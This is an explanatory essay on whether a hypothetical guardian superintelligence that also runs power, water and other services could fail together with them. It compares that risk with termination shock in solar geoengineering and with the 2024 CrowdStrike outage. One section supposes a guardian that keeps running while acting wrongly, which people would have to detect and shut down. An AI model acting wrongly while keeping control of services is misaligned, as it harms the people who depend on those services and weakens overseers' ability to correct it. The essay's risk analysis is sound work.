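# Losing an AI protector and AI-run essential services in the same failure

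## The argument that one failure could remove both protection and survival

A guardian AI is a proposed superintelligent system, far more capable than any person or human organisation, that would protect humanity from every catastrophic threat. No such system exists. The proposal comes from debates about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. Its supporters see it as the only dependable defence against technologies that might one day let a small group destroy civilisation. Survival also depends on the essential services of power, water, food, medicine and communications. If the guardian also ran those services, or shared computers, software or electricity supplies with the systems that did, one breakdown could cause a joint failure, in which people lose the guardian's protection and, over the same period, the services they need to survive without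 it.

The case for a guardian starts from the fact that society could not learn from a catastrophe of this size and do better next time, so it would have to prevent every one. Supporters argue that this would require forecasting dangerous technologies accurately before anyone invents them, preparing defences ahead of time, watching the whole world continuously, and having the power to stop any threat found. They think no human institution could do this, but a superintelligent AI could if researchers solved AI alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue what people want, and governments created an international body able to appoint and instruct the guardian. In one version, the guardian would also cap the intelligence of all other AI systems, and of people, so that nothing could overpower it. This would leave no other system strong enough to take over if the guardian failed.

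The danger of a joint failure comes from how people might build and use a guardian, since the proposal does not require it to run essential services such as a waterworks. A trusted and very capable system is an obvious candidate for other jobs, and even a guardian with no other jobs needs electricity, chips and network links that essential services also need. "Guardian" here means the single protector, although *my take on the problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses "guardian AIs" for many safe systems that would watch and counter dangerous ones.

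### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The proposal rests on a worry that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His main example is an imagined history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of fissile material, which is hard to produce, and Bostrom regards that as luck.

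Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no mechanism reliably makes states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake. Human motives also vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity.

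Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world stable: restricting technology, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He thinks the first two hold limited promise and that general protection would need both policing and governance. He does not propose a guardian AI, though one would in effect supply both from one machine. He warns that global governance could create a "single point of failure", meaning a world government taken over by a pernicious ideology or a special interest, but the phrase fits an AI protector at least as well.

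Whether the world is vulnerable remains an open question, as Bostrom says, although he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is not. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calls the opposing view the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that capabilities that would make the world vulnerable are extremely unlikely to arise, even if it stays semi-anarchic. He sees a continuum of positions between the two, and notes that the answer depends on contingent facts as well as the laws of physics. Whether a microbe can start a pandemic, for instance, depends partly on how well existing immune systems can respond to it. The joint-failure argument holds only if the world is towards the vulnerable end. In a friendly world, losing the guardian would do little harm, and the joint failure would amount to a very bad infrastructure failure.

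### Five premises and the evidence each one needs

The argument breaks down into five claims:

1. The guardian and essential services share parts. To establish this, somebody has to list what each one runs on, including data centres, power supplies, network links, AI models, software updates and repair crews, and then follow the list down through the suppliers' own suppliers.
2. The guardian fails. With no guardian to observe, the evidence has to come from less capable systems, and how far their record carries over to a superintelligent one is uncertain.
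3. Services then stop. A list of shared parts cannot settle this, because a waterworks might lose its AI and go on pumping under manual control. Records of real outages can, and so can tests in which operators disconnect the AI on purpose.
4. Nobody can restore the services in time. This compares two durations: how long a restart takes when the usual tools are missing, and how long people can live without the service.
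5. The threats that the guardian held back arrive meanwhile. Here the evidence concerns how often such threats arise, and whether the guardian's absence would bring more of them.

The claim about threats is the hardest to assess. If dangerous attempts came at random, once a decade on average, the chance of one occurring during a one-month gap in protection would be slightly under 1%. Random timing may be a reasonable assumption for asteroids, but it is a poor one for people, because someone the guardian had deterred would have a reason to act as soon as it failed. However, a society without electricity may lose the ability to make the weapon in question. Bostrom allows that technological regress can close a vulnerability again, but he adds in a note that it need not, since a stock of finished nuclear weapons could outlast the industry that made them.

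### Four ways a guardian could fail

A crash, a power cut or an attack could stop a guardian. Everyone could then tell when protection had ended, and operators would know to switch services to whatever fallback they had.

The AI could instead degrade, missing more threats or giving slower and worse instructions. Operators would then have no clear moment to switch away from it, and might keep relying on it well after they should have stopped.

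A guardian that kept running but acted wrongly would be worse for services than one that stopped. A fallback designed to start when commands cease would never start, because the commands would keep coming. Someone would have to recognise the fault, work out which systems it had reached and cut the connections, all while the machine still had worldwide authority. Even ending the fault at its source might not be enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to, because other systems and people may already have acted on the component's outputs.

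Finally, people could switch the guardian off on purpose. If there were no emergency, they could choose the date and move services elsewhere first, although dependence on the AI would make the decision harder. In an emergency, they would not have time to move the services. If the guardian acted wrongly, people might therefore shut it down knowing that they would lose both its protection and the services it ran.

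### Common causes, cascades and tight coupling

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes several components fail. A second alarm clock helps if the first one breaks, but not in a power cut if both are plugged into the mains. Likewise, if the guardian and the water network used the same AI model, a flaw in that model would make both fail.

In a cascading failure, trouble spreads because one system depends on another that has stopped. Dobson writes in *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures* that each failure characteristically weakens the system and makes further failures more likely. His example is a blackout that goes on to disrupt transport, communications and water supply. A water network that halted because the guardian had stopped sending it instructions would be part of a cascade.

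A common-cause failure and a cascade can occur together, but Sienicki and Sienicki warn that simultaneous failures do not by themselves demonstrate a cascade. The distinction matters because building the two systems out of different parts protects against a common cause, while protection against a cascade comes from stores, barriers and local controls that let the second system run without the first.

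How fast a failure spreads depends on how tightly the parts of a system are coupled. Coupling is central to normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. According to *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on the theory, operators of a tightly coupled system cannot delay the process or change the order of its steps. Only one method achieves the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. The only buffers, backups and substitutes are those the designers deliberately included. In a loosely coupled system, people can often improvise with whatever is at hand.

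Hospitals are a familiar example of tight coupling. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a patient-safety page on Perrow's book, notes that once staff have started some processes, they must complete them within a certain time. For example, a surgeon cannot stop halfway through an operation and finish it days later. A university is loosely coupled, because a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher and students can take many courses in a different order.

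Perrow paired tight coupling with interactive complexity, the tendency of small faults to combine in ways that neither designers nor operators foresaw. At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided. Three had happened before, and the staff could easily have handled any of the four separately. Perrow concluded that such accidents are rare but inevitable in systems with both properties, and that society should abandon, shrink or redesign the systems whose accidents could be catastrophic. He also argued that the two properties call for conflicting forms of control. Tight coupling calls for central decisions, because only the top of the organisation sees the whole system, while complexity calls for decisions by the people nearest the fault. An AI guardian that ran services would centralise these decisions. This might work well, since a capable enough AI could follow both the whole system and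 its details. When the AI failed, though, the people nearest the fault would have to make decisions they were no longer used to making.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, find Perrow too pessimistic. They say he considers only one engineering remedy, adding backups, which does make a system more complex. Designers can also simplify a system or loosen the links between its parts. In their example, air traffic control divides the sky into sectors with strictly limited handovers and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake before it endangers anyone. The equivalent for a guardian AI is decoupling, or arranging services so that they can continue or restart when the guardian has failed. Dulac and colleagues argue that simpler, looser designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, though often with some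 loss of function or efficiency.

Perrow's theory also gives a reason to doubt the five premises taken together. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, in which gas from a chemical plant in India killed thousands of people, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with similar potential for harm. None caused a comparable disaster, because the other necessary conditions, such as a large population nearby with no warning, did not coincide. A joint failure likewise needs several things to go wrong together. This is less reassuring when the systems share parts, because some of those things then go wrong for the same reason.

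### The basic sum

Suppose that the guardian has a 1% chance of failing in a given year and that essential services have a 1% chance too. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is 1% × 1%, or 0.01%: one in ten thousand. Now suppose that half of all guardian failures also stop services. The chance of both becomes 1% × 50%, or 0.5%: one in two hundred, and fifty times higher. Services need not have become any less reliable overall. Half of their failures now coincide with the guardian's. The general rule, of which engineers use a more detailed version for backups that fail together, is

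P(both fail) = P(guardian fails) × P(services fail, given that the guardian has failed).

The second factor is easy to neglect. If the guardian's own failure rate fell tenfold, to 0.1%, but the link to services stayed the same, the joint risk would be 0.05%. That is still five times the joint risk from a guardian that fails ten times as often but independently of the services.

If anything, the comparison understates the risk of the coupled design, because failures with a shared cause tend to happen at the same time. Two independent failures in the same year may be months apart, with the guardian failing in March and the power in October.

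The chance of a catastrophe is lower than half a per cent, because repair must also come too late and a threat must also arrive. If each of those had a one-in-ten chance, given everything before it, the chance of a catastrophe would be 0.005%, or one in twenty thousand. All these figures are illustrations, and nobody has measured any of them for a guardian.

### The fragile world hypothesis

David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* gives reasons to expect more links of this kind. Working within Bostrom's framework, Manheim describes how an accumulation of beneficial technologies and ones with mixed effects could endanger civilization, even if no single technology would destroy it. He hypothesizes that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will increase until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

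In its simplest form, Manheim's argument is that a system that needs all its components fails whenever any of them fails. If the components fail independently at rates F₁, F₂ and so on, the system's failure rate is 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)… . With a hundred components at 1% each, that is about 63%. He uses farming as an example. The old family farm needed the family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and could often borrow from the neighbours. A modern farm needs satellite positioning, specialised chips, internet access and remote servers, and may be unable to run its irrigation without the servers.

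Manheim's argument that fragility will keep growing assumes that new technology will continue to favour efficiency over resilience in at least one critical system, that economic growth will not create enough abundance to make robustness cheap, and that weak points will stay hard to find. He says the hypothesis fails if any of these assumptions is false. Supporters of an AI guardian can best reply by challenging the third, because a superintelligent AI might find hidden dependencies that no human auditor would. The guardian's policing would not help, because, as Manheim notes, preventive policing does not reduce fragility, and a fragile system can fail without being attacked.

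Growing fragility leads to collapse only under three further conditions:

- People cannot go back to something simpler, because they have scrapped the old equipment and the workers who knew the old methods have left.
- Failures are rare enough for society to build systems far more complex than it can maintain or replace before one breaks.
- Failures either set each other off or share a single point of failure. Carmakers discovered such a point after the 2011 tsunami in Japan, when they learned that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which the tsunami had shut down.

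The condition about rarity applies most directly to a guardian AI. Small failures prompt repairs and keep alternatives in use. A guardian that worked almost perfectly for decades would give operators good reason to retire their older systems, leaving no backup when it eventually failed. Greater reliability, which lowers the first factor in the basic sum, could therefore raise the second.

Restarting could be a problem in itself. In an earlier draft, *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World* (2018), Manheim imagines two network protocols, one for transmitting data and one for routing it, that have come to need each other to start. The network runs without trouble because its engineers set it up before this circular dependence arose. After a complete stop, they could restart it only with older software, which they might have to send by post.

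Manheim supports these claims with economic reasoning and well-chosen examples. He does not measure fragility across a whole economy, and he thinks the risk to farming is probably not yet critical. He also concedes that computer networks have stayed robust because their designers intended them to. This exception favours Dulac and colleagues, since it suggests that fragility may be the default but deliberate design can prevent it. Design still has limits, because engineers build tolerance for the faults they expect.

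### Disaster, collapse and extinction

A joint failure that met all five premises might still fall far short of ending humanity. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that widespread failure of services is not by itself an existential outcome, and they distinguish several outcomes. A disaster may be enormous and still leave societies able to recover. Irreversible collapse means that people survive but permanently lose the capacity to restore a viable civilisation. Extinction means that no humans remain alive. They also define permanent disempowerment, in which people may live in comfort but have lost any real influence over the future and any means of regaining it. Each step from one outcome to a worse one needs its own evidence. For example, a national power grid that is still down after a year does not show that the failure is permanent.

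Bostrom's threshold for devastation is well below extinction, since 85% of humanity could survive such an event and might rebuild. In a 2018 draft, Manheim similarly finds it implausible that no self-sufficient group with enough genetic diversity to continue would survive a near-complete collapse of food supplies. But he worries that shortages would probably build up gradually, giving desperate people time to fight over what remained, and that a well-supplied group would have little chance of escaping notice in a closely connected world.

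Sienicki and Sienicki express the risk from catastrophes as the chance that a catastrophe occurs multiplied by the chance that it then ends in one of the permanent losses. They caution that a safety measure can improve one factor while worsening the other, so only the products are worth comparing. In an invented example, the chance of a catastrophe over some period without a guardian is 10%, and 5% of catastrophes end in permanent loss, for a total risk of 0.5%. A guardian cuts the chance of catastrophe to 1%. But if most of the remaining catastrophes are ones in which the guardian has failed and taken essential services with it, perhaps 60% of them end in permanent loss, and the total risk rises to 0.6%. If services could keep running without the guardian, so that the share stayed at 5%, the total risk would fall to 0.05%, a tenth of the risk with no guardian.

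## Solar geoengineering that stops when society collapses

A guardian AI that prevented most catastrophes but made the rest deadlier would closely resemble solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. In the most studied version, stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would spray reflective particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. Volcanoes do something similar. *The Geoengineering Put* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) notes that the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the planet by about 0.5 °C over the next two years. The paper cites estimates that a full-scale programme would cost $10–20 billion a year, a small fraction of the cost of giving up fossil fuels. No country is doing this today. The particles would offset warming without removing the carbon dioxide that causes it, so somebody would have to keep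 spraying.

### The double catastrophe

*Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) describes how solar geoengineering could turn a survivable disaster into an unsurvivable one. In its scenario, emissions keep rising. Extreme weather, or signs that an ice sheet is about to collapse, creates demand for a fast remedy, and a group of countries starts spraying aerosols into the stratosphere. Temperatures level off, but carbon dioxide continues to build up. Everyone understands that stopping would be dangerous, so the spraying continues for as long as society is able to maintain it.

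Then a pandemic, a nuclear war or another disaster unrelated to the climate destroys that ability. The particles drift towards the poles and fall out of the stratosphere within about five years. Temperatures rise by about 2 °C per decade, ten times the rate of warming when Baum and colleagues wrote, until they approach the level they would have reached without the spraying. They rise faster if more carbon dioxide has accumulated.

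The survivors are probably farming communities, cut off from trade and running out of fertiliser and fuel. Baum and colleagues think such people could get by with manual labour, as most people have through history. Rapid warming would make this much harder. A few days of high heat at the wrong moment can ruin a harvest. Stored food can cover some bad years, but farmers would also have to guess which crops would suit the changing climate, without scientists to advise them and perhaps without the right seeds. Baum and colleagues say they cannot rule out human extinction, and they call this part of the scenario a crude sketch.

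The severity of the outcome depends on who was spraying. A lone country might stop because of a local war or a change of government, but the rest of the world would be intact and could take over the spraying, if only to phase it out gradually. A broad coalition would be much harder to stop. Neither world war would have stopped one, since both left major industrial countries with their technology intact. But a coalition's programme could last longer and so mask more warming, and any disaster large enough to end it would already have killed a large part of humanity.

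Baum and colleagues turn the scenario into a rule for deciding whether to spray. They count only the risk of permanent destruction (PD), meaning the permanent end of advanced civilisation, with extinction included. They assume that successful geoengineering carries almost no such risk, and that nobody would stop spraying unless a disaster forced them to. Spraying then reduces the risk if

P(R) × P(PD | R) > P(D\*) × P(PD | D).

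The left side is the chance that ordinary climate change, with no spraying and no other disaster, permanently destroys civilisation. On the right, D is a double catastrophe, and D\* is the set of disasters that civilisation would survive on their own but not with rapid warming added. If the left side were 0.1% over a century and the right side 0.2% (both figures are invented), then under the rule the world should not spray, even though spraying would very probably spare it a century of harm.

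Baum and colleagues find it quite plausible that civilisation would endure climate change without geoengineering. If so, following the rule would mean humanity suffers great damage to protect its existence. They even consider giving up research into geoengineering so that later governments are not tempted to use it. Someone who also gives weight to the damage could reasonably decide otherwise. The rule also does not account for the possibility, which Baum and colleagues acknowledge, that a cooler world would be better able to withstand pandemics and wars.

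### Months of grace and spare aircraft

In the best-known reply, *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, Parker and Irvine (2018) object that researchers had studied how bad a sudden stop would be but had hardly asked how likely it was. They define termination shock as a rapid and substantial rise in global temperature after spraying stops. They argue that it can happen only if the spraying was masking a lot of warming, stops suddenly, and stays off for many months.

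Only a large programme can cause a shock by stopping abruptly. About half of the eventual warming from an abrupt change arrives within ten years, so if 0.2 °C per decade is the fastest tolerable extra warming, a programme that provides up to 0.4 °C of cooling can stop overnight without a shock. Operators can safely stop a larger programme by phasing it out slowly. At 0.2 °C per decade, they would need 50 years for each degree of cooling.

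The condition on duration gives people time to act. Once spraying stops, the quantity of particles falls by a factor of about 2.7 each year, so 92% would remain after a month and it would take more than eight months to lose half. Less than 1% would remain after five years, which fits the lifetime Baum and colleagues give. The oceans and atmosphere also take time to warm. Parker and Irvine conclude that temperatures would not rise appreciably if spraying resumed at its old level within a few months. SRM360's explainer *What Is Termination Shock?* (2026) cites a later study in which a one-year interruption reduced the cooling by about 20%, and the cooling recovered quickly afterwards. With another proposed method, brightening clouds over the sea, people would have only weeks to act, because the particles last for days.

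Resuming spraying within months would require working aircraft. A large programme would fly hundreds of them from many airfields, so saboteurs would struggle to destroy them all at once, although Parker and Irvine acknowledge that a cyberattack might disable the whole system. Even then, any capable party could restart the spraying with backup hardware. Parker and Irvine assume that the equipment would cost $50 billion, plus $12.5 billion a year to operate. At those prices, world output would have to fall by more than 90% before spraying cost the 20 largest economies over 1% of their remaining output. The United States or China could afford it alone after losing 70% of its output. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21%.

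People might also choose to end the spraying. Parker and Irvine think a sudden stop of this kind is unlikely, because even opponents would prefer a gradual phase-out, just as few opponents of a nuclear power station would want to close it by causing a meltdown. Anyone who did want an abrupt stop would have to impose it on every country able to spray. Parker and Irvine acknowledge that this is also troubling, since a poor region harmed by the spraying might have no way to end it.

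A global nuclear war, an asteroid strike or a catastrophic pandemic could still disable every country capable of continuing the programme, and few policies would help. Parker and Irvine call the double catastrophe scenario compelling, but they add that geoengineering is not unique, because losing modern farming or healthcare would also deepen a global disaster. They also say that a system might not be made resilient even if it could be. The two papers therefore agree that only an enormous catastrophe would end a well-backed programme. The remaining dispute is over how often one might come and whether a weaker shock could do the same.

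### Whether anyone would restart the spraying

Tang and Kemp (2024), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, reply that Parker and Irvine expect too much of governments in a crisis. They point to the COVID-19 pandemic, when another three billion vaccine doses would have brought benefits of $17.4 trillion at a cost of at most $120 billion, yet production stayed low. Governments that missed such a bargain in a moderate emergency might not resume spraying after a terrible one, even though they could afford to.

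After a nuclear war, the spare aircraft for solar geoengineering might be damaged or grounded, leaders would be trying to find food, and former enemies would have to cooperate. A severe pandemic could leave too few people or resources to spare. An extreme solar storm could damage power grids, satellites, navigation and aircraft electronics together, and the disruption could last months or years. The storm could disable the spare fleet along with the working one, without killing anyone directly. Estimates of the chance of such a storm in a given decade vary widely, from 0.46% to 20.3%.

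Tang and Kemp call this a latent risk, one that lies dormant in normal times and becomes active when society is already in trouble. They argue that geoengineering makes the likely outcomes of climate change milder but the unlikely ones much worse. It also ties the climate closely to the world economy, so that the failure of one spreads to the other. They suggest that AI might one day manage the spraying, which would add opaque decisions to the possible faults. Still, they think the danger is confined to the largest disasters and the heaviest spraying, and they regard natural disasters and terrorism as fairly easy to guard against.

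Fewer countries could supply a backup than could afford one. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, conclude that only the United States and China could spray on a large scale over the objections of other nations. Cooling the planet by 1 °C by mid-century would take a hundred or more specialised aircraft. According to SRM360, even a smaller programme near the poles, using modified versions of existing planes, would take at least a decade to prepare. A country with the money but no fleet could not build one during a grace period of months. The commentator Peter Dynes points out in *The New Termination Shock* that all the aircraft might also depend on the same fuel.

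Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, describes governments and companies that increasingly seem to pursue geoengineering for strategic advantage. Such rivals might not help each other in an emergency, but their distrust might also lead them to build duplicate systems. Parker and Irvine note that the European Union, China and Russia all built their own satellite navigation systems even though they could use the American one.

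Climate scientists have not settled how risky solar geoengineering is. In June 2026 Raymond Pierrehumbert, Julia Slingo, Michael Mann and Valérie Masson-Delmotte published *‘Termination shock’*, a public appeal to trust expert warnings about geoengineering's risks to the planet. Three months later, a leading scientist told a panel in New York that the technology had no "showstopper" risks and deserved serious consideration, according to the publisher Frontiers in *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026).

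### A threat that grows behind the protection

Hartzmark and Shue use the term "ecological debt" for the warming that solar geoengineering masks, which is the gap between the actual temperature and the temperature that the carbon dioxide in the air would otherwise produce. The debt grows with every year of emissions, and in a termination shock the masked warming arrives rapidly. Spraying can also make the debt grow faster. In their economic model, it lowers the price that governments put on carbon, which raises emissions and weakens the incentive to invent ways of removing carbon from the air, the one technology that could eliminate the debt.

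Estrada, Bastien-Olvera and colleagues (2026), in *Economic assessment of SRM under socio-political and geophysical tipping dynamics*, examine the long-term risk of masking a growing amount of warming. A programme with a 1% chance of failing permanently each year has about a 63% chance of failing within a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). At 0.5% a year the chance is almost 40%, and at 0.1% it is about 10%. They respond directly to Parker and Irvine, arguing that optimists have overlooked the damage caused by rapid warming and the fact that safe spraying depends on good government. In their model, faster warming makes catastrophic damage more likely, even at moderate temperatures.

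If the world never cuts its emissions, a moderate improvement in a programme's reliability can increase expected losses. These losses are greatest when the yearly chance of failure is about 3%, and they are smaller at 10%. A programme that fails often tends to fail early, when it is masking little warming. At 3% it lasts for 33 years on average and is masking much more warming when it fails. The losses shrink again only when failure becomes so rare that it probably never happens.

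Estrada and colleagues find that spraying is economically worthwhile if countries cut emissions quickly, failure is very unlikely and any phase-out is slow. They see a paradox in this, because governments would turn to geoengineering after failing to cooperate on emissions, yet safe spraying needs the same cooperation. Their figures depend on assumptions about catastrophic damage that they call speculative. They also assume that a stopped programme never restarts, so their model estimates the damage if a restart fails but does not test Parker and Irvine's claim that a restart would succeed.

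Hartzmark and Shue also assume that spraying cannot restart once it stops, and they set the chance of termination at 0.5% a year. In their main calculation, people are still better off with geoengineering. Clean energy or carbon removal often arrives before spraying begins, and when spraying does begin, it prevents decades of damage before much held-back warming builds up. Geoengineering can leave people worse off if termination is very likely and does heavy damage while carbon levels are still moderate. Much of the difference between the two studies therefore comes from their assumptions about how much harm rapid warming would do, which nobody has observed.

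### How far the likeness to a guardian AI holds

Like the spraying, a guardian AI would need constant upkeep, and the threat it holds back could grow. If it only intercepted attacks, the knowledge and equipment needed to make terrible weapons could spread for decades without doing visible harm. Meanwhile, police forces, inspectors and treaties might weaken from lack of use. But a guardian that also helped people destroy stockpiles and develop vaccines would reduce the underlying threat, as carbon removal reduces the warming that spraying hides. The hidden threat would be harder to estimate than hidden warming, because scientists can estimate the warming from the carbon dioxide in the air but have no instrument that measures the attacks a guardian has deterred.

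The two cases differ in what causes the collapse. In the double catastrophe, society collapses and the protection ends as a result. Aircraft that spray particles don't provide essential services, so if they all stopped, hospitals and power stations would keep running and a working society would have months to resume the flights. If a guardian ran essential services, its own failure could start the collapse. A software fault might be enough, without a war or pandemic first.

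The main reassurance in the geoengineering debate is that people would have strong reasons to keep spraying, which is why Baum and colleagues could ignore the risk of an unforced stop. That reassurance does not apply to a guardian, which can break even when people have good reasons to keep it running. Applying the rule from Baum and colleagues to a guardian therefore requires another term on the right side. This term is the chance of a joint failure that starts with the guardian, multiplied by the chance that such a failure ends in permanent destruction.

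If services could run without the guardian, the new term would be small and the comparison would be much like the one for geoengineering. Otherwise, the comparison would have to include the guardian's full ordinary failure rate. Even at 1% a year, the guardian would be more likely than not to fail within a century.

Geoengineering has a grace period of months without anyone planning for it, because the particles fall slowly and the oceans warm slowly. SRM360 contrasts this with a power grid, whose failure people feel almost immediately. If a guardian ran the grid and failed, people would have no more time than in any other grid failure, unless they had full reservoirs, stored fuel and food, and local controls that keep working without instructions. For the loss of protection, the grace period would be the time an attacker needed to prepare, which might be a year for someone who had to build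 a laboratory and zero for someone who already had a finished weapon. Vaccines and the earlier destruction of stockpiles would still protect people after the guardian stopped, much as particles already in the stratosphere keep reflecting sunlight.

If the protection itself does harm, a long lag after a halt prolongs that harm. *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* (2026), from the geoengineering company Stardust, would require particles that mostly clear within a year or so of a halt, and a system that operators can phase down over years. Designers of a guardian would face the same conflict. Services that kept obeying its last instructions would keep running after it crashed, but would also prolong the damage if those instructions were wrong.

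A backup for an AI guardian would be harder to provide than backup aircraft. A second guardian would have to exist before the first one failed and start without the power and networks that the first had been running. It would also need to be free of the same flaw, and how independent such backups are is a difficult question. Unlike a parked aircraft, a spare superintelligence might be as dangerous as the systems that the guardian was there to restrain. The version of the proposal that caps the intelligence of every other AI would forbid a second guardian.

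Parker and Irvine's small programme can stop overnight without a shock. An AI guardian could have a similarly limited role, supplementing human defences that people kept in working order. Losing it would then expose them to somewhat more danger, but they would not need to replace it within months. Such a guardian would prevent fewer catastrophes than its supporters hope for, just as a few tenths of a degree of cooling would leave most of the warming in place.

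## The CrowdStrike outage of 2024: security software that disabled the computers it protected

On 19 July 2024, Falcon, a security product made by the American company CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million of the computers it was protecting. The cause was a faulty update, not an attack. It was a small-scale example of a protector and the systems it protects failing together. The outage led security engineers to reconsider how much access a security product needs, and the same question applies to a guardian AI.

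### How one extra field crashed the computers

Falcon puts a program called a sensor on each computer that watches for signs of an attack and blocks whatever looks malicious. The sensor's code changes only when CrowdStrike issues a new version, which has to pass Microsoft's certification tests. CrowdStrike updates the detection rules more often, sending them out as data files so that sensors can recognise a new kind of attack without waiting for new code.

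CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a February 2024 version of the sensor that could detect attacks misusing named pipes, a Windows feature that lets programs exchange data. The detection rules had 21 fields to compare with activity on the computer, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. This did no harm at first because every rule had a wildcard, which accepts anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never looked for the missing value. Four updates with rules of this kind worked as expected in March and April, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024).

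On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, aimed at malicious pipes that analysts had only recently seen in attacks, according to its *Technical Details*. One of the rules specified something other than a wildcard for the 21st field. When Windows next reported activity of this type, the sensor tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, an error called an out-of-bounds read. If an ordinary application does this, Windows can usually close it and carry on. But Falcon did it inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault stops the whole computer.

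CrowdStrike had several chances to catch the mismatch. Its 12 automated test cases all used the wildcard. The program that validates new rules checked them as if the sensor would supply 21 values. Nobody ran the July rules through the part of the sensor that reads them, and that part did not check whether a value existed before trying to read it. CrowdStrike also skipped a staged rollout, in which a few computers receive an update first and the rest wait until it has proved harmless.

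As at Three Mile Island, several small faults had to coincide to cause the outage. But the remedies support Dulac and colleagues' more hopeful view that simple design changes can prevent such accidents. On the day of the outage, CrowdStrike wrote code to check the number of fields, and six days later it added a check inside the sensor to stop it from reading past the end of the list.

### Why people had to repair the machines by hand

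CrowdStrike replaced the faulty file after 78 minutes. Computers were at risk if they ran a recent version of the sensor and downloaded the file between 04:09 and 05:27 UTC, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*. CrowdStrike's own systems kept working, and the corrected file was available through the usual channel, but a computer had to stay on long enough to download it. Falcon's kernel component loads early when a computer starts, to catch malware that launches before ordinary programs. Many computers therefore loaded the faulty file again at every restart and crashed before they could download the new one.

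CrowdStrike's *Revised statement on Falcon content* (2024) offered a workaround for machines that could not stay online. Someone had to start each computer in a limited recovery mode and delete the faulty file. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft released a tool the next day to speed this up, though administrators needed a working Windows computer to prepare the USB stick it ran from. Customers brought many machines back within hours. By 29 July, ten days after the crash, about 99% of sensors were online again. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the recovery was nearly complete.

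The crash hit less than 1% of the world's Windows machines, but it paralysed airlines, banks, hospitals, stock markets, government agencies and emergency services, and it cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion, according to the trade publication Channel Dive. Organisations that run important services are the most likely to buy this kind of protection. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* found disruptions to nearly 1,100 separate services at 759 American hospitals. More than half of those services had no clinical role or could not be classified. The researchers tested whether hospital systems responded over the internet, which cannot show how many patients were harmed.

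The outage is good evidence that a fault in a protector can stop services that nobody has attacked. It is weaker evidence about recovery from a joint failure, because the people making the repairs still had electricity, telephones and more than 99% of the world's Windows computers. If a protector were built into every control system and failed in the same way, repair crews might have none of these.

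### What a protector gains and risks inside the kernel

Security companies have good reasons to put their software in the kernel. Pavel Yosifovich, a Windows specialist interviewed by Channel Dive, explains that Windows can notify a kernel component when a program is about to start, and the component can end the program before it does anything. Security tools in user mode, the more restricted setting where ordinary applications run, have traditionally learned about a new program only after it has started. A malicious program that runs very briefly might finish its work by then.

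A protector in user mode is also easier to attack. Jeff Tang, a security consultant, points out that it has the same powers as the malware it is meant to stop, so each has the same chance to disable the other. Criminals already use programs that switch off security tools. Protectors also run slower in user mode, and Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET worries that customers whose computers slowed down would turn protections off.

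However, any serious mistake in the kernel can stop the whole computer, and each update could introduce one. Microsoft's certification offers limited help because it tests the software with the current detection rules, which CrowdStrike keeps changing afterward. Deep access also helps an intruder who takes control of the security software. *A critical exploit bypasses Microsoft Defender in Windows 11 and Windows 10* (Okemwa, June 2026) reported a flaw in Microsoft's own security software that gave attackers full control of PCs.

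All of these considerations apply to a guardian. From inside a waterworks' control system, it could see every instrument reading, stop a harmful command before it reached a pump, and resist an intruder who had already taken over other parts of the system. But a mistake by the guardian, or an intruder who took control of it, could also affect the pumps.

### Microsoft's redesign

After the outage, Microsoft began changing Windows so that security products could do more of their work in user mode. It met the main security companies in September 2024 and launched a wider programme that November. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) reports that by June 2025 companies in the company's security partnership had to release updates to one group of computers after another and monitor the results. Microsoft also announced quick machine recovery, a feature that can deliver a fix through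 a separate recovery system to a computer that will not start. In July 2024, a computer had to stay running to receive a fix.

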